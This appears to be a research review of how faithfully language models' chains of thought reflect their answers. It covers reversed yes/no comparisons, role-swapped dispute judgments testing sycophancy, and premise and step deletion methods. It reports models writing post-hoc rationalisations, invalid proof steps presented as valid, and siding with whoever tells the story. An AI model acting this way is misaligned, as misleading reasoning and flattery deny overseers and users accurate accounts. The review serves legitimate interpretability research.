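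The model's sorting is only moderately reliable. Human readers who labelled the same pairs agreed with 79% of its "changed facts" labels, 52% of its "flipped answer" labels and 32% of its "switched arguments" labels. In some of the disputed "flipped answer" cases, the human readers had missed a real flip.

### Invented reasons or changed recall

Arcuschin and colleagues call the behaviour "implicit post-hoc rationalization". On this account, the form of a question biases the model towards yes or no before it starts reasoning, and the model then writes reasons to fit that answer. The argument has three parts. First, a model applying one stable rule to the same facts couldn't give the same answer to a question and its reverse. Second, the bias appears across a whole kind of question, so it can't come from anything peculiar to two particular books. Third, the bias never appears in the chain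 of thought, which therefore omits a factor that helped decide the answer.

The researchers also suggest a rival explanation, that changing the word order may change which facts the model recalls, though they grant that they haven't established which way the causation runs. Such a change in recall would be unsurprising, since training stores facts in one direction. If Gemini 1.5 Pro recalls 800 pages in one conversation and 600 in the other, and compares the numbers correctly both times, each chain of thought accurately describes how it reached its answer. The inconsistency would then come from unreliable recall rather than from making up reasons for an answer the model had already settled on.

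The simplest version of this rival explanation, that recall merely varies from one conversation to the next, does not explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers about the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*. The model cannot recall when the film came out. Without thinking, it answers that it does not know, and with thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013 when asked five times. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 when asked whether *Taal*, a film from 1999, came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes 23 times out of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. The yes answers place *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 in the first case and after 1999 in the second. If recall did not depend on the question, the dates would have had a similar spread in both cases.

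The bias towards yes could also arise during recall. The words "released later than" may lead the model to recall a late date for the first film and an early one for the second, and the dates it gives would still be the ones that decided its answer. A researcher could distinguish this from a bias towards the answer itself by putting both dates in the prompt, which should remove only a bias that comes from recall.

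Arcuschin and colleagues reply that some models use the same facts and still argue differently. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of those pairs with switched arguments but no changed facts was 18%. But this figure depends on the "switched arguments" label, which human readers confirmed least often. Facts and arguments are also hard to separate. A model that uses latitudes in one conversation and continents in the other has recalled different facts, even if both sets are true.

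The study's internal evidence comes from an activation probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained it to predict, from the model's activations before any reasoning, how often the model answers yes to a given kind of question, and tested it on sets of facts left out of its training. The best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation between kinds of question, but the researchers picked it after trying a wide range of layers and 11 positions in the prompt. The training data also included sets closely related to the test sets, such as the longitudes of American cities when the test was on their latitudes.

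This result is weaker evidence for rationalisation than it may seem. The activation probe predicts the average lean for a kind of question, not the answer to any one question. If the wording biases recall, that lean would be just as predictable in advance. The probe also worked best at a colon, and the only fixed colon in the paper's printed prompt comes before the question, after words such as "about books". At that point a left-to-right model has processed the topic but not the titles or the comparison, so it can't have computed an answer yet. The result is also only a correlation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further by altering activations along such a probe direction, which changed the model's answers.

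The same study by Arcuschin and colleagues also provides evidence that doesn't depend on recalling facts about obscure items. They gave six models problems from the Putnam, a very hard American university mathematics competition, and looked for correct answers that rested on a plainly invalid step. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the written argument can't have established it.

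Such steps appeared in 18.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct solutions without thinking and 4.4% with thinking. The model often recognised them as invalid when asked in a new conversation. They also appeared in solutions to the 2024 exam, which was held after the models were trained, so memorised solutions don't fully explain them. A model may still have guessed the answer from a few small cases rather than settled on it before it began reasoning.

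There is good evidence that the form of a question influences some models' answers in a way that their chains of thought leave out, whether it acts on the answer directly or on what the model recalls. There is weaker evidence that the models settle on an answer first and produce the reasons afterward. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, so the rates are probably lower for well-known facts than for the obscure items used here.

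### Disputes told from each side

A role-swap test applies the same design to a quarrel. The model reads one person's account and judges whether the narrator was at fault, then does the same with the other person's account in a separate conversation. The suspected bias is towards the user rather than towards answering yes or no.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, started without a swap. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. On average, eight models cleared 42% of the posters whom other users had blamed. This could be flattery, but it could also mean that the models apply a more lenient standard than Reddit users do. A lenient standard should still favour the same party when the other one tells the story, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, added the swap. They took 1,591 posts whose authors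 the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each from the side of the person at fault. The models could reply only "at fault" or "not at fault", and the score is

S = (1/N) · Σ c(pᵢ) · c(pᵢ′)

where *N* is the number of pairs, pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the two accounts of one dispute, and *c* is 1 if the model clears the narrator and 0 if it doesn't. A pair adds to the score only when the model clears both narrators. The average over 11 models was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15%, GPT-5 22%, DeepSeek-V3 65% and Llama-3-8B 68%.

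Clearing both narrators of blame is a weaker sign of inconsistency than answering yes to both halves of a comparison, since two people can quarrel without either being at fault. The score also doesn't detect the opposite bias, so a model that blamed every narrator would score a perfect 0% despite being just as inconsistent.

A bigger difficulty is that retelling a story, unlike swapping two names, usually changes the facts. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother went out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A reader of one version therefore has different evidence from a reader of the other. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short student project by Wang, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the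 measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial. In the same project, DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, scored 49%, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. GPT-4o's score fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The scores should have fallen sharply if the models were siding with the user simply for being the user, so much of the effect may come from the models accepting whichever one-sided account they are given.

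The studies of yes-or-no pairs and retold disputes tested only models from 2025 or earlier. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the retold disputes to newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They compared each model's public chat website with its programming interface, which researchers normally use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and 43% on the website, with its reasoning mode off in both. Developers may add hidden instructions and other features to the website version, so role-swap scores from the programming interface may not carry over to the version that most people use.

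## The smallest set of premises that keeps the answer

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, as the reversed comparisons showed. Deleting parts of the input is a way to look for the reason without relying on the model's account. Here, the reason means the smallest part of the input that still produces the answer.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, made this case for classifiers. They wanted explanations that work for any model and need no access to its internals. Their proposal is the sufficient input subset, a minimal set S of parts of the input x for which

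f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the model's score for a decision, τ is the threshold at which it makes that decision, and x_S is the input with everything outside S masked. A sufficient subset supports the decision by itself. Carter and colleagues object to looking instead for a small part whose removal changes the decision, because a part found this way still depends on everything around it.

In one experiment, networks read beer reviews and predicted how the reviewers had rated the aroma. A human reader had marked the sentences about aroma in some reviews, but those sentences alone often failed to preserve the network's prediction, so the network was also relying on other text. Subsets of the text that were sufficient for one kind of network were usually insufficient for another, and one kind often needed only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which may not refer to smell.

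### Masking and formal guarantees

Carter and colleagues masked a feature by replacing it with its average value in the data. The test therefore shows that S is sufficient when the rest of the input takes those particular values. Researchers in formal explanation ask for more, namely that the decision stays the same whatever the rest of the input is:

- Masking: f(x_S, z) = f(x) for one chosen filling z
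- Formal guarantee: f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every possible filling z

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a minimal set with this guarantee a sufficient reason. It is also called a *PI-explanation* or an *abductive explanation*, according to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023). Their example classifier admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. Passing the exam and having applied before is one sufficient reason for admitting him, and passing the exam and having work experience is another.

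Masking can give a different result for Greg. If most applicants have applied before, a search that replaces masked values with typical ones will find that passing the exam is sufficient on its own, because the typical values include a previous application. But a first-time applicant with low grades and no experience who passed the exam would still be rejected.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) obtains the guarantee by translating a whole network into mathematical constraints. A solver then looks for any input that agrees with x on S but leads to a different decision. If no such input exists, S is sufficient. This method needs the network's weights, and researchers have mostly made it work for small networks and simpler models such as decision trees. For a large language model, it is also unclear what "every possible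 filling" would mean, because almost no set of premises would guarantee the same answer if the rest of the prompt could be any text, including "answer no".

The choice of filling makes a large difference in practice. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, took sets of pixels that two methods had found sufficient for recognising handwritten digits, and checked how often each set preserved the decision under three kinds of filling:

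| Rest of the image | Anchors (an earlier method) | Sufficient input subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes chosen by an attacker | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Random values | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| All zeros | 16.1% | 46.1% |

The same pixels can look almost perfectly sufficient or mostly insufficient, depending on how the removed pixels are filled in. This may be partly because a mostly blank image is unlike the images the model was trained on. Deleting sentences from a prompt is also just one kind of filling, so a set of premises that keeps the answer when the others are deleted is sufficient only in that sense.

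### Sufficient, irreducible and smallest sets

Let P be a set of n premises, and let A(S) be the answer a system gives when it has only the premises in S.

- S is *sufficient* if A(S) = A(P).
- S is *irreducible* if it is sufficient and A(S without i) ≠ A(P) for every single premise i in S.
- S is *smallest* if it is sufficient and no sufficient set has fewer premises.

A smallest set is always irreducible, but the reverse need not hold.

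Carter and colleagues, like the formal researchers, aim for a stricter kind of minimality, in which no smaller subset of S is sufficient. For logical proof, this is the same as being irreducible, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Other kinds of answers can change when premises are added. Suppose the egg problem also says that Ana finds 5 eggs in the fridge and gives 5 eggs to Ben. Deleting one of these sentences changes the answer from 21 to 16 or 26, but deleting both leaves it at 21. The five sentences about eggs are therefore irreducible, although three of them would be enough. This happens even with a solver that makes no mistakes. Carter and colleagues can prove only that no single part of their subsets can be removed.

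### Greedy deletion and its cost

To find the smallest set with certainty, a researcher may have to try all 2ⁿ subsets. Carter and colleagues use greedy backward deletion instead:

1. Start with all n parts.
2. Try removing each remaining part, and record the model's score for the original decision.
3. Permanently delete the part whose removal lowers the score least.
4. Repeat until nothing is left.
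5. Put the parts back, beginning with the last one deleted, until the score reaches the threshold.

The search continues after the score first drops below the threshold because further deletions sometimes raise the score again, which can lead to a smaller set. For n sentences, the search takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 trials. That is 210 trials for 20 sentences, which have 1,048,576 subsets, and 820 trials for 40 sentences, which have about a trillion. To find further subsets, Carter and colleagues mask the one they have found and search the remaining parts again.

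The search takes fewer checks in logical proof. Ignatiev and colleagues go through the n premises once and delete each one the conclusion doesn't need, which takes only n checks. One pass is enough because a premise that is needed stays needed as others are deleted. With a language model, a premise that was needed earlier can become unnecessary after later deletions, so the search has to recheck premises it has already kept, which may again take on the order of n² checks.

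Finding an irreducible set therefore takes fairly little computation, but finding the smallest is hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that for a common type of neural network the problem is NP-complete when the filling is fixed, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the set must keep the answer for all fillings within a given range, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder still. Settling for a set that is nearly the smallest doesn't help much. With a fixed filling, guaranteeing a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero. Keeping the whole input already comes within a factor of n, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee.

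These results concern the worst case as inputs grow. A logic puzzle with ten premises has only 1,024 subsets, and a researcher can test them all.

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a small sufficient set along with each decision. The training penalises sets that are large or fail to preserve the decision. They tested this on BERT with SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The trained network kept 39% of the words on average, and these preserved its decision 95.9% of the time when a mask symbol replaced the rest. Carter and colleagues' method, applied to an ordinarily trained BERT, kept 12.7% of the words but preserved the decision only 49.3% of the time. Bassan and colleagues' training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But it produces a different network, so its sets can't explain the original network's decisions.

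### Two irreducible sets for one conclusion

Consider four premises and the question whether x is C:

1. All A are B.
2. All B are C.
3. x is A.
4. x is C.

The answer is yes. If the search deletes premise 4 first, it has to keep {1, 2, 3}, because the proof needs all three. If it deletes premise 1 first, the chain is broken and premise 4 has to stay. Premises 2 and 3 then contribute nothing, so the search deletes them and ends with {4}. Both results are irreducible, but only {4} is the smallest. A search that goes through the premises once in random order has a one in four chance of starting with premise 4 and ending with the larger set.

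Every premise has zero leave-one-out necessity because the others can substitute for it, as with the sentences about the boxes and the 24 eggs. Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary only if it appears in every sufficient reason, and no premise here does. They propose combining the sufficient reasons into one "complete reason", which here is "premise 4, or premises 1, 2 and 3 together". A complete reason can be more practical than a list of sufficient reasons because, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out, a decision may have exponentially many of them.

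Deleting premises in pairs recovers what single deletions miss. The answer loses its support if premise 4 and any one of the others are both missing. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses the term "necessary reasons" for minimal sets of this kind, which contain at least one element of every sufficient reason. In its example, a college rejects an applicant, and there are two sufficient reasons:

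- a low SAT score, a medium grade average and a failed interview
- a failed essay and a failed interview

The failed interview is a necessary reason by itself because it is in both sufficient reasons. The low SAT score and the failed essay together form a second necessary reason, and the medium grade average and the failed essay together form a third.

When there are two irreducible sets, it is harder to claim that the smaller one is *the* reason for the answer. A model given all four premises might read the answer from premise 4, or it might work through the chain and ignore premise 4. Testing it on {4} and then on {1, 2, 3} can show that each set is enough for the model to reach the answer, but not which one it used when it had all four.

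Asking the question with no premises is also useful. If the model still answers yes, the empty set is sufficient, and every search for a smaller set will end there. Carter and colleagues' procedure returns no subset in the equivalent case, when the model makes the same decision for an average input.

Two studies instead ask models to name the minimal premises. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025), a theorem prover prunes the premises of a theorem until none can be removed, and a program mixes the remaining premises with distractors. Pruning does not by itself rule out another minimal set among the distractors, so a model could give that set as a correct answer and be marked wrong.

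*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) uses collections of premises described as non-redundant, so that each provable statement has exactly one minimal set. "Non-redundant" must therefore mean more than that no premise follows from the others. None of the premises "all A are B", "all B are D", "all A are C" and "all C are D" follows from the rest, yet they prove that all A are D in two ways, through B and through C. A unique set makes scoring fair, but a model might be able to name the premises of a proof without being able to use them, or the reverse.

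### Essential and redundant rules

If a model's answer depends on the premises that matter, it should change when an essential rule is deleted but not when a redundant one is. Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, tested this with three small models: BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B. In their example, Anne is green or blue, and it follows from six rules that she is cold, rough, young and nice. The rule that young people are cold is redundant because Anne's colour already makes her cold.

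They fine-tuned the models on 80 problems of this kind, with four true-or-false questions each, and tested them on changed versions. Besides deleting rules, they added a contradictory fact and rewrote rules in logically equivalent forms. The last column gives the score of a system that always answers "true", if the other problems resemble the printed example:

| Test | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama | Always "true" |
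|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant rule deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Essential rule deleted | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Contradiction added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two to five rewrites combined | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

Bao and Fu conclude that the models complete a familiar chain of rules without checking that every link is present. But the last column suggests a simpler explanation, that a model could have learned to say "true" regardless of the rules from problems like the printed original, where all four correct answers are "true". The 25% for the deleted rule assumes that the missing link is the one from cold to rough, so that only the conclusion that Anne is cold still follows. Bao and Fu describe the models' scores with the rule deleted as near chance, but guessing would give 50%.

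The zeros are no easier to interpret. In the printed contradictory version, the intended answer to every question is "false", on the grounds that a cautious reasoner would reject all the conclusions. But in classical logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so "true" is at least as defensible.

The rewrites are more informative. Turning rules into their contrapositives left all three models at 100%, and no single type of rewrite took any model below 95%. A model that always gave the same answer would also be unaffected by these changes. But Qwen2 fell to 64.5% when several rewrites were combined, so its answers were not constant and depended on wording that should have made no difference. As in tests of converses, the training problems would need to include false statements as well as true ones.

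When an essential premise is missing, the best reply is often that the question has no definite answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) defines a premise as essential if the other premises alone don't determine a unique answer. When such a premise was missing, the reasoning models it tested tended to write long, repetitive chains of thought without identifying what was missing.

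Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, which the solver uses to work out how to translate new sentences. For each example, they counted the questions that need a word found in no other example. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example was the only source of a needed word. In the other seven, any single example could be deleted without losing a needed word.

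Majmudar and Filatova deleted the example whose removal did the most damage to each puzzle and told three frontier models to abstain if the remaining information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained and often still answered correctly. They may have known the language or seen the puzzle, since the collection goes back to 2010. But the count treats each written word as one unit, and a solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from related forms in other examples, so Majmudar and Filatova don't claim that the changed puzzles are strictly unsolvable. A correct answer shows either that the model used outside knowledge or that the example was less essential than it looked.

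### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

González and Nori, in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), changed conditions inside a problem rather than deleting sentences from it. They used two quantities from the theory of causation, for a condition X and a conclusion Y:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that Y would have been false without X, given that both are true.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that Y would have been true with X, given that both are false.

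Their main example uses the whole numbers from 1 to 400, with "divisible by 3" as X and "divisible by 6" as Y. A number divisible by 6 would lose that property if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so PS is 134/267, or 0.50.

To get the corresponding values for a model, González and Nori asked it whether each number is divisible by 6, then asked again with a changed assumption about divisibility by 3. They put the answers into these formulas, where "do" means that the condition is set by assumption:

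PN = [P(Y) − P(Y | do(not X))] / P(X and Y)

PS = [P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y)] / P(neither X nor Y)

GPT-4's values were 0.984 and 0.505, close to the true ones. GPT-3.5 answered the ordinary questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong. On the other problems, about sums of three numbers and sharing sweets, even GPT-4 failed to match both values. All these models are now old, and González and Nori did not ask them to write out a chain of thought.

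The measure magnifies small errors. Only 16.5% of the numbers are divisible by 6, so if a model wrongly says yes to 5% of the questions that remove divisibility by 3, its PN falls from 1 to (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or 0.70. At a 20% error rate, PN is negative, which is impossible for a real probability. González and Nori found the same sensitivity in simulations, and argue that error rates alone would make models look better than they are. But the size of the effect depends on how rare the conclusion is, so scores on different problems are hard to compare.

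The formulas also assume that making X true never turns Y from true to false. This holds for divisibility but not for the sums, where X is "the first number is even" and Y is "the total is even". Changing the first number from even to odd always changes whether the total is even, so the true PN is 1, but the formula gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0. A model whose answers had nothing to do with the first number would also get about 0, which may be why GPT-2, the weakest model, seemed accurate on necessity for this problem.

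Another difficulty is that the hypothetical questions have impossible premises, such as that 10 is divisible by 3. Because 10 is even, that premise implies that 10 is also divisible by 6. A model that answers that it is not is correct about arithmetic but fails the test. The score therefore partly measures how readily a model follows a stated rule that conflicts with known facts.

### Deleting parts of a few-shot prompt

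A few-shot prompt contains worked examples that show a model what to do. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) shortens such a prompt with delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. The method tries deleting large chunks first, then smaller ones, and stops when it can't delete any single remaining piece.

The researchers' prompt showed how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. They counted a deletion as successful only if the model still gave the same expressions for two test inputs, both in the first run and in a repeat. If the second run disagreed, they recorded the result as unresolved. Across six models, each at two levels of randomness, the search removed an average of 65.3% of the characters (range 38.4% to 87.3%). The models mostly needed the labels and logical expressions and could do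 without the ordinary prose. The shortened prompts may be unreadable to people and may no longer test the same ability.

Larger models generally tolerated more deletion, but the paper names size as the dominant factor in one place and model family in another. Six models from four families are too few to separate the two effects. The shortened prompts also varied within a single model. Gemma 2 could do without 1,110 of the 1,749 characters at the lowest randomness setting and 1,273 at the higher one.

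Alfageeh and colleagues also gave each model the prompts that the search had shortened for the others. Prompts shortened for some models worked on many others, and some models could use the prompts shortened for most other models. This suggests that some of the remaining text was useful for the task in general, not just to one model. Carter and colleagues' subsets, however, usually failed to transfer between networks. Trying a sufficient set on a second model is an easy way to look for parts that matter only to the first, though models with similar training may share the same quirks.

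## The smallest set of reasoning steps that keeps the answer

The model writes its own reasoning steps, whereas the premises come with the problem. Researchers can delete steps to find out which ones the model must be given to reach the same answer again. It is harder to tell whether the model needed to write the other steps to reach that answer the first time.

### Deleting steps from a finished chain

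The procedure is roughly the same in every study:

1. The model solves a problem and writes a chain of thought.
2. A program splits the chain into steps, usually sentences or numbered lines.
3. The program deletes some steps and gives the model the question and the remaining steps.
4. It adds a phrase such as "So the answer is", so that the model has to answer at once.
5. It compares the new answer with a reference.

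Without the fourth step, the model could simply write the missing steps again.

The reference answer can be the model's own or the correct one, and the choice matters when the model is wrong. Suppose a model working on the egg problem writes "4 × 6 = 24", then adds the 3 broken eggs instead of subtracting them and answers 27. If the reference is the model's own answer, the mistaken step may well be essential, because without it the model might answer 21. If the reference is the correct answer, the full chain isn't sufficient, so there is nothing to shorten. Using the model's own answer therefore lets researchers study how errors arise, instead of limiting them to chains that reach the correct answer.

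Chowdhury and Manocha's stricter criterion measures how much the probabilities of all the answers change, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They could remove 46% of the steps on average when only the top answer had to stay the same, 39% when they allowed a divergence of at most 0.10, and 34% when they allowed at most 0.05.

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) deletes individual tokens from a chain of *n* tokens and keeps a share ρ, fixed in advance. It selects the tokens to keep so that a likelihood-based score changes as little as possible. A separate "pruner" model computes that score, so the remaining tokens are the ones important to the pruner's score and may not be the ones important to the model that wrote the chain.

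### Sufficiency and attainability

Nikankin and colleagues carried out the most careful of these studies. They used five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, three DeepSeek-R1 models and Olmo 3. The problems came from MATH-500 and from HARP, a larger collection of mathematics problems. The reasoning chains averaged 68 to 191 sentences, depending on the model and the problems.

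The researchers call a subset of steps *T* sufficient if at least four of five sampled completions give the correct answer. This threshold of 0.8 allows for an occasional sampling error.

A bare "The answer is 21" would also pass this test, so Nikankin and colleagues also require a subset to be text the model might plausibly have written, which they call attainability. They measure it with perplexity (PPL), the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from five equally likely options.

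Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(answer stated at once) − PPL(full chain)]

The full chain scores 1, and the correct answer placed directly after the question, with no reasoning steps, scores 0. If those two texts have perplexities of 2 and 22, a subset of steps with a perplexity of 5 scores 1 − 3/20 = 0.85 and passes the threshold, which is again 0.8. A subset with a perplexity of 8 scores 0.70 and fails.

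The exact threshold matters little. On MATH-500, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave similar results, while at 0.99 the search kept extra steps only because the text read unnaturally without them. The measure is also fairly lenient, because a missing step mostly makes the next few tokens surprising, and averaging over a long text dilutes this effect. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model would have written the shortened chain by itself.

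### Which problems survive the filters

Nikankin and colleagues delete steps that give the answer away before the search. A step counts as giving the answer away if it is sufficient alone, puts the correct answer in a box, or announces an answer in a phrase such as "Therefore the answer is". They then discard the problem if the remaining steps are no longer sufficient.

They also discard problems that the model can solve without reasoning. They give the model the question followed immediately by "So the answer is", and keep the problem only if at least four of five answers are wrong.

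The filters leave a minority of the problems in MATH-500:

| MATH-500 problems left | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 |
| Model finished its chain | 479 | 453 |
| Model fails without reasoning | 397 | 339 |
| Chain gives the correct answer | 330 | 291 |
| Chain still sufficient without answer-giving steps | 235 | 121 |

The last filter removes the most chains. For the DeepSeek model, more than half of the remaining chains no longer led to the answer once the answer-giving steps were deleted. In the chains that passed, the model could reach the answer without writing out the final steps. The results therefore describe problems whose last steps are easy for the model, and they may not hold for other problems.

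### Core sizes under three orders of deletion

Models often reach the answer well before they stop writing. Nikankin and colleagues therefore first look for the sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch of the chain that passes both tests. Its average length was between 34% and 64% of the chain. They then search this prefix for a short subset of steps that still passes, which they call a "core reasoning subsequence".

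The greedy search keeps a deletion only if the remaining steps still pass, and it never tries to delete the last step of the prefix. The researchers compared three ways of deciding which steps to try first:

- *By activations.* Calculations inside the network estimate how much a small change to one step would alter the probabilities of later steps. The search drops steps with no direct or indirect influence on the answer, then tries the rest from least to most influential.
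- *By a judge.* Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the text, picks out the steps that don't contribute and ranks the others by importance.
- *At random.* The search tries all the steps in random order.

The table gives the size of the core as a share of the sufficient prefix. The first two columns of figures are plain averages over the five models:

| Order of deletion | HARP | MATH-500 | Range over all ten combinations |
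|---|---|---|---|
| By activations | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.0–30.8% |
| At random | 28.3% | 27.2% | 21.8–33.4% |
| By a judge | 38.0% | 36.9% | 31.4–42.5% |

For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HARP, the average chain has 99 steps, the prefix is about half of that, and the core is about a quarter of the prefix. The model can therefore answer correctly from roughly one in seven of the steps in the full chain.

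Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations identify the important steps more precisely than the text does. The comparison with the judge supports this, but ranking by activations does only slightly better than random order. It shortens the core by about 2.5 percentage points of the prefix on average, and in one of the ten combinations, Olmo 3 on HARP, it produced a longer core than random order did (26.3% against 24.1%). An appendix table lists that activation-ranked core as 20.1% instead, which would make it shorter than the random one.

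The near tie suggests that the result depends mostly on the check after each deletion. A bad ranking does limited damage when the search puts back every step whose removal changes the answer. Rankings matter far more without such a check. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives each step a "true thinking" score, deletes a fixed share of the steps at once and prompts the model with the rest. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, kept most of its accuracy on mathematics problems after losing the lowest-scored half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when the highest-scored steps were deleted first.

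Random deletion shrinks a chain almost as far as activation-ranked deletion, which also suggests that a chain has many small sufficient sets. If only one existed, every successful search would end there, and the order of deletion would not affect the final size. If there were just a few, a random search would often get stuck at a much larger set. A researcher who labels the steps in one core "important" and the deleted ones "removable" may therefore partly be recording the order of deletion. Counting the steps that the activation-ranked and random cores share would show how far the labels depend on that order.

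The judge's cores show that an irreducible set can be far from the smallest. Its search, like the others, continued until no single step could be removed, yet its cores were about 50% larger than the activation-ranked ones and larger than the random ones in all ten combinations. One possible reason is that a good reader first removes restatements and connecting remarks, leaving a series of bare calculations that may score too low on attainability for the search to delete much more. Another is that the steps a reader considers essential aren't the ones the model relies on when it has to answer immediately.

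Individual labels can look strange. In GPT-OSS's chains, the search kept "Let's compute vectors" and "not perfect square" but removed a correct calculation that the numbers from 0 to 26 add up to 351.

Chance probably accounts for some of these oddities. A subset that gives the right answer only half the time will get at least four out of five right in 19% of trials. If 15 steps are left to try and each deletion leaves the success rate at 50%, at least one deletion will almost certainly pass by luck, and the search then continues from the smaller set. Some cores may therefore fall well short of 80% on a second test. Retesting each finished core with fresh samples would show how many do.

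### The preprint on minimal cores

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chowdhury and Manocha used shorter chains and a wider range of subjects. They tested GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two DeepSeek-R1 models on six datasets covering mathematics, expert science questions and everyday knowledge. Chains had an average of 9.9 steps, and the search kept 5.3 of them. They report that 46% of the steps were removable and that the models kept their original answers in 86% of cases.

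The share of steps that can be removed and the share of answers that stay the same both vary with the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, 61% of GPT-5's steps were removable and 96% of its answers stayed the same. On AIME problems, the figures for the smaller DeepSeek model were 34% and 77%. The removable share also depends on how the text is divided. It was 51% for sentences and 33% for paragraphs, because a paragraph has to stay if any part of it is needed. Prompting for concise reasoning lowered the share to 32%.

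The 86% retention rate is puzzling because the search deletes a step only if the model's answer stays the same. The paper proves that the final set must then be sufficient, so the models should have kept 100% of their answers. The appendices define retention by the same comparison with the full-chain answer and state that the search never forces a deletion that breaks sufficiency. The paper does not explain the missing 14%.

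Random variation is one possible explanation. If a deletion passed by chance, the answer could change when the researchers ran the finished core again. Having the model answer twice from the complete chain would show how often its answer changes when no steps are missing. If it changed in 14% of cases, the deletions would have done no harm, but if it never changed, the search wasn't doing what the paper describes.

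One of the printed examples also fits the definition poorly. The problem gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b², which is 58. The chain has six steps, and the core is said to have three. Two of the six steps give the result as 58. If the core includes either of them, a model could copy the answer from that step, making the other two core steps unnecessary. If it includes neither, the core still has more than a capable model needs, since one of the remaining steps is 100 = a² + b² + 42. The example may only be a simplified illustration, but Chowdhury and Manocha don't describe a filter for answer-giving steps like the one Nikankin and colleagues use. Without one, a search can preserve the answer by keeping a step that states it.

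As a baseline, Chowdhury and Manocha deleted steps at random without checking the answer. With half of the steps gone, the models kept 47% of their answers on average, compared with 79% with the greedy search. This baseline is much weaker than the random search in the other study, which did check each deletion, so the two results don't conflict. It may even be too weak, because a capable model that still has the question and half of its own reasoning should do clearly better than guessing. On StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions, random deletion preserved 55% of the answers, while guessing would preserve half.

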